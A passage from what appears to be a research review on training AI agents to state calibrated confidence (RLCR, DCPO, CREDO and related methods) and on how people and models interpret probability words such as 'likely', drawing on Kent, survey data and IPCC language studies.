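| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Llama-8B (distilled) | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |

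RLCR lowered the ECE in every row, including on unfamiliar tasks, so the basic effect is reliable for models of this size. The near-perfect ECE of 0.03 has not recurred. The loss in accuracy ranges from zero to seven points.

If RLCR reduces accuracy, it seems to do so on the hardest problems. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, compared with 40.0% for an ordinarily trained model that also had to state a confidence. On three easier sets, RLCR was slightly more accurate. The reward may explain this difference. At 90% confidence, the reward is 1.80 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, but at 10% confidence it is only 0.20 higher, so a model that accurately reports low confidence on a hard problem gets little extra reward for solving it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the AIME result is itself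 uncertain because the competition has only 30 problems a year.

### Starting habits and the few numbers models use

Training can only reward a confidence level that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. They also prove that the push training gives towards or away from a given number shrinks in proportion to how often the model writes it. Suppose a model attempts each question eight times and states a confidence below 50% in 5% of its attempts. For about two thirds of the questions (0.95⁸ = 0.66), none of the eight attempts will include such a number, so they provide no evidence that one would have earned a higher reward.

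The model still relied on a few high confidence values when trained with RLCR. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted between those values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of attempts that were right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 100%, the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns confidence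 from all the examples but reasoning only from the right ones. Adding CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on familiar tasks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, and raised accuracy slightly. It also improved four other training methods.

Stating confidence as a number also worked better than choosing a word. With CalibSFT and RLCR, a model that wrote a probability to two decimal places had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.86 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.16 and 0.80 for a model that chose between "low", "medium" and "high".

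Fan and colleagues also found that stated confidences cluster around a few values. In mathematics, the RLCR model's confidences gave reviewers only 15 distinct thresholds for separating answers to accept from answers to check. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's confidences clustered at the extremes. By contrast, the histograms in Damani and colleagues show confidences across the whole range, but they have only ten bars, which a dozen distinct values could fill. Damani and colleagues' original experiment also used a different model and different questions.

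Fifteen confidence values could be enough for a reviewer with one or two thresholds, unless right and wrong answers share a value near a threshold. In the programming tests by Fan and colleagues, one model gave its highest confidence value to half of its answers. A reviewer relying on those values would have to either accept that half unchecked or check every answer.

### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

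RLCR gives one reward to the whole output, so a badly chosen confidence estimate can count against good reasoning. If the model solves a problem but states 10% confidence, it earns 0.19. If its other attempts at the problem earned 0.99, training would make both the successful reasoning and the 10% estimate less likely. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that when a model is overconfident, and its confidence is at least somewhat higher for right answers, the changes that would raise accuracy conflict with those that would improve calibration.

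DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) scores the confidence separately from the reasoning and answer. The reasoning and answer get the usual 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence scores higher the closer it is to a target that combines the attempt's own outcome with the share of attempts at the same question that were right. On the 2024 AIME, DCPO's accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 32.8% for RLCR, and its average ECE over five mathematics sets was 0.13, compared with 0.14.

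The gain in accuracy has held up better than the gain in calibration. Fan and colleagues also found DCPO more accurate than RLCR in mathematics, 72.2% to 68.2%, but its ECE was 0.22, worse than RLCR's 0.16 and no better than ordinary training. The scoring formula may be part of the reason, because it uses the distance between the stated confidence and the target without squaring it. Suppose a model gets 70% of its attempts at a question right but cannot tell which ones, and the target is the average of that 70% and the attempt's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The target is then 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of 70% misses the target by 0.21 on average, but 85% misses by only 0.15, so the formula rewards overstating confidence. With squared distances, the best report would be 70%.

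The mixed target has another drawback, which CalibSFT shares. If an attempt has a 90% chance of being right on a question where 70% of attempts succeed, the target averages about 80%. Mixing makes training more stable, but it roughly halves the differences in confidence between answers to the same question, which Xia and colleagues found to be small already.

### Confidence that the model does not write out

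Fan and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the fact that the model samples its confidence as text, one number from several it might have written. Their method, CREDO, sets aside two special tokens, H for high and L for low. After the answer and its analysis, the software reads the probability of each as the next token and calculates

confidence = P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)]

The result can take any value between 0 and 1. It is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly towards the squared-error target, whereas RLCR can reinforce a better number only after the model happens to write one.

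CREDO offered 372 distinct cut-off points in mathematics and 932 in programming, compared with 15 and 12 for RLCR. One run in mathematics reached 75.3% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09. The accuracy is partly due to a second change, which gives more weight in training to attempts whose outcome was far from the model's confidence. Accuracy was 72.1% without this change.

Among the half of each model's programming answers with the highest confidence, 88.5% were right with CREDO, 80.9% with RLCR and 79.7% with ordinary training. CREDO's confidence ratings were therefore a better guide to which answers a reviewer should accept, but 88.5% is still below the 95% at which the reviewer in the running example would accept a patch unchecked.

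Some of this is possible without retraining. Fan and colleagues took an ordinarily trained model and replaced the confidence number it had written with the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86. Both techniques turn an internal signal into a stated confidence, so they require access to token probabilities. Outsiders cannot apply them to a commercial model that hides these probabilities, but the developer could display the result beside each proposal.

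Lee and Lee also use written numbers, but they ask for separate confidence scores for the reasoning and the answer. Their reward, RL-ARC, deducts points when the two scores differ on a right answer, or when confidence in the reasoning is high on a wrong one. On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE for three models was 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for RLCR. Some of that gain may arise because the reward favors reporting less confidence than is warranted. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the highest expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right comes from reporting 48%, and smaller weights reduce this gap. Lowering confidence helps when models are overconfident, but it doesn't help reviewers tell good answers from bad. For two of the three models, the AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was the same as RLCR's.

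### Training the choice of hedging words

All of these methods need an answer key. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, October 2025) trains a model to hedge without one. The model answers each question ten times. The confidence in an answer is the share of the other answers that do not contradict it. A table converts this share into a phrase, a second model works the phrase into the answer, and the first model is fine-tuned on the results.

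The table draws on a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022) of the probabilities people attach to such phrases. Part of it reads:

| Agreement among the model's answers | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| 90–100% | certain |

The score measures how closely the wording matches the agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The gain carried over to two other question sets. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

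The hedges reflect how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times is trained to label it "certain". The method therefore helps when a model's errors vary between attempts but fails when they are systematic. Its advantage is that it works on questions that have no answer key.

The choice of table matters as much as the training. A reviewer used to the IPCC's scale would take "very likely" to mean at least 90%, but here it means 80–90%. "Certain" covers everything above 90%, so a reviewer can't tell from the word whether the confidence clears the 95% threshold in the running example. Numbers avoid both problems, and Eikema and colleagues report that their method also works with numerical confidence.

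Damani and colleagues describe an earlier approach by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in which a model's reward depended on how confident its answer sounded to a second model acting as listener. This comes closer to what a reviewer needs, provided that the listener interprets hedges as people do.

### Long agent tasks and frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model or a long agent task. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the tasks ended in a short answer or a short program. Fan and colleagues found that CREDO's advantage in calibration grew between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging, but these models are much smaller than the ones companies sell. Claude Opus 4.6's results on ConfidenceBench show that a frontier model can state informative confidences, but they don't show what kind of training produced this ability.

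The closest evidence on agents comes from Hathidara's small model, which was much better at identifying hard tasks than at identifying bad attempts. The mixed targets in DCPO, CalibSFT and CREDO are more likely to strengthen that tendency than weaken it.

Cost is an obstacle for developers who don't already train agents. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with 32 attempts at each, or 640,000 scored attempts. The same number of coding-agent runs would cost $640,000 at a dollar each. A developer that already trains agents on test results has scored attempts to use, and could add a confidence term to the reward at little extra cost.

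The harder problem is choosing the outcome to train on. An agent rewarded for predicting whether hidden tests pass will at best become calibrated about hidden tests, and METR's review showed a large gap between passing tests and writing code that maintainers would merge. To train an agent to state the probability that a maintainer would merge its code, a developer would need maintainers' decisions, which are far slower and more expensive to collect than test results.

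## Surveys of what people and models take probability words to mean

An agent that knows its exact chance of success can still mislead a reviewer, because the word it picks for that chance may suggest a different number to the reviewer. The classic account of this problem is Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which was in charge of the US government's main intelligence forecasts.

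### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, one of these forecasts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the planners because they had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

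Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support, and readers would not have picked them up anyway. They then started from the numbers and kept five levels:

| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take | Synonyms he accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | highly likely, virtually certain |
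| Probable | 75% | 12 points | likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | chances a little better (or less) |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | unlikely, improbable |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | |

Kent's table has no row for "possible". He reserved the word, along with "could", "may" and "might", for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analysts could not estimate. He also banned qualifiers such as "serious" and "distinct". He knew that in everyday speech "possible" often means a low probability, below 40, 30 or 20%, and a reader has no way to tell which meaning the writer intends.

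Double hedges are also ambiguous. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" might mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Kent answered that only "likely" should count. A coding agent that writes "I think this should probably work" likewise leaves its reviewer unsure whether to multiply the hedges or count only one.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that words could never be so exact, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. The CIA later wrote in its introduction to the essay that Kent's efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail". *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2015) describes a survey in which NATO officers who knew Kent's scale read sentences that differed only in the qualifier. Their answers did not follow the scale.

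### Asking readers for a number

In the usual survey, people give a number from 0 to 100 for a probability word, and researchers compare the answers. An early example, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, appeared alongside Kent's essay and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average answers from 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions. The people surveyed were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was an exception. Its average was about 37%, but some people put it near zero and others near 50%, which are roughly the two uses Kent had described.

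Similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals, which matters because a proposal usually has only one reviewer. The best evidence on individuals comes from Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a number for each of 19 phrases. The table shows some of the results, as calculated by Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, and the last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of answers.

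| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94% | 5.8 | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| Likely | 73% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 3.7 | 50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 19% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| Improbable | 13% | 11.6 | 1–30% |

Kent's 75% was a good guess at what people mean by "likely", but his 30% was a poor one for "unlikely" and "improbable". He suspected this himself, and worried in a footnote to his essay that an analyst who called a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound far more dismissive than intended.

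"Realistic possibility" is similar to the phrase that embarrassed Kent, and survey respondents' interpretations of it cover nearly the same range as his colleagues' did. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski points out that the phrase has an official British definition of 40–50%.

The quiz respondents were mostly educated native English speakers, so they probably disagree less than the general public would. Knowing a reader's country or age would not help a writer much, though. In Kucharski's analysis, Americans gave estimates only about 1.03 times as high as comparable British respondents did, and differences between age groups were about as small.

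"Realistic possibility" is the vaguest phrase in the table, but with the earlier thresholds of 20% and 95%, almost all reviewers would respond to it in the same way, because almost everyone's number for it falls between them. The numbers for "almost certain" are much less spread out, but they fall on both sides of 95%, so some reviewers would take it to mean 90% and check the patch, while others would take it to mean 99% and merge it unread. "Might" and "unlikely" cause a similar problem at the 20% threshold.

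### Printing the range beside the word

American intelligence agencies eventually adopted an official scale, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how best to show it to readers. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. One group saw the sentences without the scale. The second could click on a link to the scale, the third could see the range by holding the mouse over the word, and the fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

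The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale gives 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no scale, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with the brackets. Fewer than half the people who could open the scale or the pop-up did. Those who did had overlaps of 44% and 49%, somewhat better than the rest of their groups but worse than the readers who saw the numbers in brackets.

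Even when the sentence included the range, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. People seem to treat an official definition as one piece of evidence about what the writer meant and combine it with their own sense of the word. Readers also resisted official definitions in tests of sentences from climate reports.

### Context, and the trouble with "unlikely"

The same participants also gave numbers for the words on their own. "Likely" averaged 75% alone and 73% in the sentences, while "unlikely" averaged 22% and 29%. Some of the difference for "unlikely" may come from the official ranges, which many participants could see only in the sentence task. But other research suggests that context does matter. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters, who are trained to link particular phrases to particular numbers, were just as inconsistent as other people when the context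 changed.

Part of the reason is that readers already have a view of how common an event is. Suppose a reviewer thinks "likely" could mean anything from 60 to 85%. If an agent says it has likely corrected a spelling mistake, the reviewer will probably read that as close to 85%, because such fixes usually work. If the agent says it has likely fixed a crash that nobody can reproduce, the reviewer will read it as closer to 60%. This adjustment is sensible if the agent ignored the base rate when it chose the word, but if the agent already allowed for the base rate, the reviewer is counting the same evidence twice.

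The severity of an outcome can also change how readers interpret a probability word, so the same word may suggest a different probability for a death than for an infection. This causes a problem in the expected-harm calculation, which treats the probability of an error separately from the harm it would do. If a reviewer reads "might delete user data" as a higher probability because the result would be terrible, and then multiplies that probability by the harm, they count the harm twice.

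If "likely" means 70%, people usually take "unlikely" to mean less than 30%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negatives, except for those using the word "chance". Mosteller and Youtz offer a rough rule that adding "very" or a negative prefix halves the distance to the end of the scale. "Likely" at 70% is 30 points from the top, so "very likely" should be 15 points from the top, at 85%, and "unlikely" 15 points from the bottom, at 15%.

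The rule works well for intensifiers in Kucharski's newer data. It predicts 86% for "highly likely" and 9.5% for "highly unlikely", while the means were 85% and 9%. It is less accurate for negation, where it predicts 14% for "unlikely" and people said 19%.

The asymmetry also varies in size between surveys. If the two words were mirror images, their averages would add up to 100. They add up to 85 in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis, 92 in Kucharski's quiz, and 97 for the isolated words in the Australian survey. For the words in sentences from intelligence reports, they add up to 102, and the asymmetry disappears.

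In those sentences, however, people disagreed far more about "unlikely" than about "likely", with standard deviations of 20.7 and 13.0. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive phrase draws attention to reasons an event will happen, while a negative one draws attention to the event not happening without indicating what would happen instead. People also have less chance to learn what "unlikely" means in practice, because they notice events more than non-events. The difference in spread is much smaller for the isolated words in Kucharski's quiz, at 11.3 against 10.3, so context probably contributes a good deal to the disagreement over "unlikely".

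An agent therefore can't assume that "unlikely to break anything else" and "likely to leave everything else working" give a reviewer the same information. Based on the averages from Kucharski's quiz, the first suggests a 19% chance that something else will break, and the second suggests a 27% chance.

### Models as readers of probability words

AI systems also have to interpret these words when they act as second reviewers or read each other's reports. Early language models did this poorly. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) gave models a description and a conclusion, and tested whether they preferred a fitting probability word to one that was wrong by at least 40 percentage points. GPT-2 chose correctly 46% of the time, slightly below chance, while two human researchers did so about 90% of the time.

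Current models do much better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions. It repeated this ten times per model and compared the averages with those of Mosteller and Youtz.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at 37%. The models' numbers for the other expressions were also higher than people's, but by less. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models put these two words about 5 points higher on average.

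Some of that difference may come from the age of the human data. The models' total of 96 is much closer to the 92 from Kucharski's quiz and slightly below the 97 from the Australian survey. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's use of the words may have changed since 1990. They also found that the upward shift was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but they call this only suggestive. The 2-point difference was not significant when the models had to explain their answers.

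A 5-point shift is small compared with the disagreement among people. A developer could correct for the shift by having the agent choose slightly different words, but no wording would suit both a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% and one who takes it to mean 85%.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. It also produced some strange errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90% after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

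### From a number to a word and back

A model that writes a hedge has to turn a probability into a word, and the reader then has to turn the word back into a probability. Petridis and colleagues measured how much a model loses when it does both. They gave it a number x, asked for a word, and then asked in a separate request what number that word stood for. If the second number is x′, the error is

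e = |x − x′|

Each model's error is an average over 150 trials. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points, because numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100 are on average 25 points from 50.

Some error is unavoidable when a model uses only a few values. If it uses k values, the best it can do is divide the scale into k equal parts and return the middle of each part. Each part is 100/k wide, and a number inside it is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the smallest possible error is

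25/k

| Model | Distinct values returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

For the best models, most of the error comes from inconsistency rather than a shortage of words. Four small models did worse than always returning 50, and for Mistral-7B the researchers could not show any link between the number it received and the number it returned.

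Even an error of 5 points can put a patch on the wrong side of the 95% threshold. The test is also lenient, because the same model writes and reads the word. When one company's model reviews another's work, differences between the models add to the error. The models could exchange numbers instead of words.

Whether a model judges a claim to be true can also affect how it interprets someone else's hedge. Belem and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Petridis and colleagues, asked models what probability a speaker had in mind when using a given word. The models gave higher numbers for claims they judged true than for claims they judged false. People do this too, but much less. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

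If the effect persists, it adds to the problem of shared blind spots, because a reviewing model that misses the same error as the agent will also read the agent's "probably" as stronger than the agent meant.

### The case for words and the case for numbers

Many organisations, from intelligence agencies to medical practices, still prefer to express probabilities in words, which are easy to produce and fit naturally into a sentence. Kent admitted that his opponents had a good point that many readers want only the general idea and will not notice a carefully chosen term. Psychologists have also found that most people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, so words are convenient mainly for the writer.

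A more serious argument for using words is that a number can suggest knowledge the writer doesn't have. An agent that writes "73%" seems to claim that it can tell a 73% chance from a 71% one, and no agent tested so far comes close to that. The word "likely" is openly vague, so it doesn't imply such precision.

A numerical range can be as vague as a word like "likely" without leaving the reader to guess its limits. "About 75%, and very unlikely to be below 60% or above 85%" is no more precise than "likely", but it means the same thing to every reviewer. The range should come with a best estimate, because reviewers need a single probability to apply the rule for when to check. Rounding the estimate also helps to avoid false precision. More than half the answers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10, and people who round their own estimates this way are unlikely to mistake "70%" for a measurement.

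Experience in one Canadian intelligence unit suggests that writers can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe how, between 2004 and 2011, its director, Barnes, had analysts add a score out of ten to their verbal judgments, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like the result of a calculation. Barnes says they came to accept the scores, and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments. This is a manager's account of his own reform, so it shows that such a system can work but not how much it improved decisions.

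Numbers also let reviewers check the writer's record. Nobody can compute a Brier score for "possible", and an agent that uses the word for every doubtful patch can never be shown to be wrong. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for cases where the analyst could give no odds. But a reviewer still has to decide what to do with a patch described that way, and a base rate would be more useful, such as "about a third of my patches for bugs like this have passed".

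### The same number can lead to different choices

All these surveys measure how people interpret probability words, which is only part of what a reviewer does with them. The participants had nothing to gain or lose from their answers and no proposal to inspect. A reviewer can inspect the proposal itself and may give its probability words little weight.

Translating a phrase into a probability can also miss part of its effect on readers. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people read that there was "some possibility" a medical treatment would work, and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the first description, although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. People seem to take the positive phrase as a recommendation and the negative one as a warning,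 whatever number they attach to them. "This may well fix the bug" and "it is not certain that this fixes the bug" could divide reviewers in the same way, even if a survey gave both phrases the same average. Researchers have to watch people accept, check or reject actual proposals to learn whether a particular wording changes what reviewers do.

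## The IPCC's uncertainty language and the tests of its readers

Publishing a scale and making every writer use it is one way to stop readers from guessing what probability words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has tried this since 2000. Its current scale dates from 2010, and psychologists have tested it on thousands of readers and on some of the experts who write the reports. The results are useful to anyone who wants AI agents to use "likely" consistently.

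### Evidence, agreement and confidence

In the IPCC's early reports, each group of authors expressed uncertainty in its own way. *Uncertainty* (2022), a short history of the IPCC's scheme, describes how the three working groups could still choose between several methods in the fourth assessment. An outside review then recommended a common standard, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

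Under the note, authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". They then combine the two ratings into an IPCC confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should raise the level, but there is no formula, so two teams can give the same combination different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only the two ratings.

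The IPCC confidence level is not a probability. A physicist can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the evidence for that 50% is excellent. For probabilities the IPCC has a separate likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
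| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms with an asterisk are extras for occasional use. Mastrandrea and colleagues also call the boundaries "fuzzy", so 65% can still count as "likely".

How much the authors know determines which scale they use:

| What the authors know | What they report |
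|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, or its rough size | A confidence level if possible |
| A range of values | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, which should rest on high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution itself, or a set of percentiles |

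The note recommends that authors give numbers where they have them. If the evidence supports "90–95%", they should write that instead of a likelihood term. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a fact.

### Ranges inside ranges

The upper ranges all end at 100%, so each contains the ranges above it. An event with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. "Likely" therefore means "at least 66%", which lets authors commit to a minimum they can defend without saying how much higher the true figure might be.

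The drawback is that readers have to guess why the author chose that word. Under the note, authors should use the wording that conveys the most information, so one reader could reasonably assume that the author would have written "very likely" if they could, and take "likely" to mean 66–90%. Another could reasonably follow the table and allow for anything up to 100%.

Nesting also makes it hard to catch a writer who is too cautious. Suppose an agent calls 100 patches "likely" to work and 97 of them do. The agent made no mistake by the IPCC's table, although its reviewer may have wasted a lot of time on checks. If "likely" ended at 90%, the same record would show that the agent was underconfident.

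### How one finding gets its labels

The fifth assessment's estimate of climate sensitivity shows the scales in use. Climate sensitivity is the amount of warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, lists the evidence the authors had, which included ancient climates, recent temperature trends, the effects of volcanic eruptions and computer models. From these they reached four conclusions:

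- The sensitivity is positive. The authors gave no probability for this.
- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence.
- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1°C, with high confidence.
- It is very unlikely to be above 6°C, with medium confidence.

In the table, the last three correspond to probabilities of at least 66%, at most 5% and at most 10%. A reader can work out that the chance of a value between 1 and 6°C is at least 85%, because the chances of a value below or above that range add up to at most 15%. But a reader can't get a best estimate from the labels, or tell how the rest of the probability divides between values just below 1.5°C and values just above 4.5°C.

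The confidence levels show that the authors trust their upper limit less than their lower one. Someone planning for the worst case may therefore want to allow for more than a 10% chance of exceeding 6°C. But "medium confidence" doesn't indicate how much more, or what evidence is missing. For that, the reader has to find what the note calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors judged the evidence.

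### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson tested the likelihood terms on the public in a study published in 2014, which Budescu (2016) describes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, from 25 samples in 24 countries. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one stating that heat waves will very likely become more frequent, and gave the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey. One group read the sentences as printed, with the IPCC's table available. The other group saw the numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

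| Term | Official range | Readings within the range, word alone | Readings within the range, word and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

The averages are 27% and 40%, which match the figures in FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The first group could have looked up every word, so a table that readers have to consult helps little. Wintle and colleagues found the same with the American intelligence scale.

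In every sample, people tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" in the heat-wave sentence to mean about 70%.

This drift towards 50% would often do little harm in reviews of AI proposals. Under the running example's assumptions, a reviewer who reads "very likely to work" as 70% will check the patch, which at worst wastes one check.

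Printing the range helped most with the extreme terms, where it roughly doubled the share of correct readings. Even so, 63% of the people who saw "greater than 90%" gave a number outside that range. In the Wintle study, only 18% of best estimates fell outside a range printed in the sentence. The American ranges are wider than 10 points for most terms, which makes them easier to hit. The subject probably matters too, because many people have firm views about climate change. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, point out that readers tend to interpret the terms in line with what they already believe. Few reviewers have firm views about a patch, but they may have them about the agent that wrote it.

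Budescu also blames the ranges. He and other colleagues asked the same participants what the four terms meant in daily use, and used the American answers to choose new cut-off points. About 40% of British and Australian participants' readings of the IPCC sentences fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Changing the definitions therefore helped about as much as printing the numbers had. Some of the gain is automatic, because the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrow and a wider range includes more answers. But cut-off points based on American answers also matched British and Australian readings better than the official ones did, so they seem to reflect how English speakers use the words.

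He recommends combining the two remedies. The ranges should follow ordinary usage and no longer overlap, and every term should appear with its range. Authors who know more could narrow the range, for instance by writing "likely (65–75%)" where the default is 60–85%. He offers that default only as an example, but it is the same range that held the middle 80% of answers for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz.

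### Why "unlikely" can sound like a dispute

A reader can correctly understand what probability a word stands for and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing the IPCC's "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability", which present the event as possible.

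In the first experiment, 301 British residents gave these phrases similar probabilities, averaging between 15 and 19%. But when they completed a sentence about a flood, 91% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the area would not flood, such as its distance from the river, compared with 21% of those who saw "there is a small possibility". They also imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist described a temperature rise in one of these ways. When the scientist said "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

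A later experiment put the difference in numbers. About 800 people read one version of an IPCC projection that warming might reach 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it:

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree | Readers who focused on the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| It is likely that it will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |
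| There is a small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |

Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people learn this from conversation, where "that's unlikely" is often a reply to someone who has claimed too much. People also use "unlikely" for extreme values. When people were shown a graph of projected sea levels and asked which rise was "unlikely", about 60% chose one that no model had produced.

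The size of the effect depends on the subject. In newspaper headlines it was more than five times as large for a temperature rise in Australia as for a fall in rainfall in Africa. It shrank or disappeared when the projection already went beyond what participants expected. The participants all lived in Britain, and nobody has shown that climate scientists or officials respond the same way. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) found in earlier answers about IPCC sentences that negative wording made people's readings worse.

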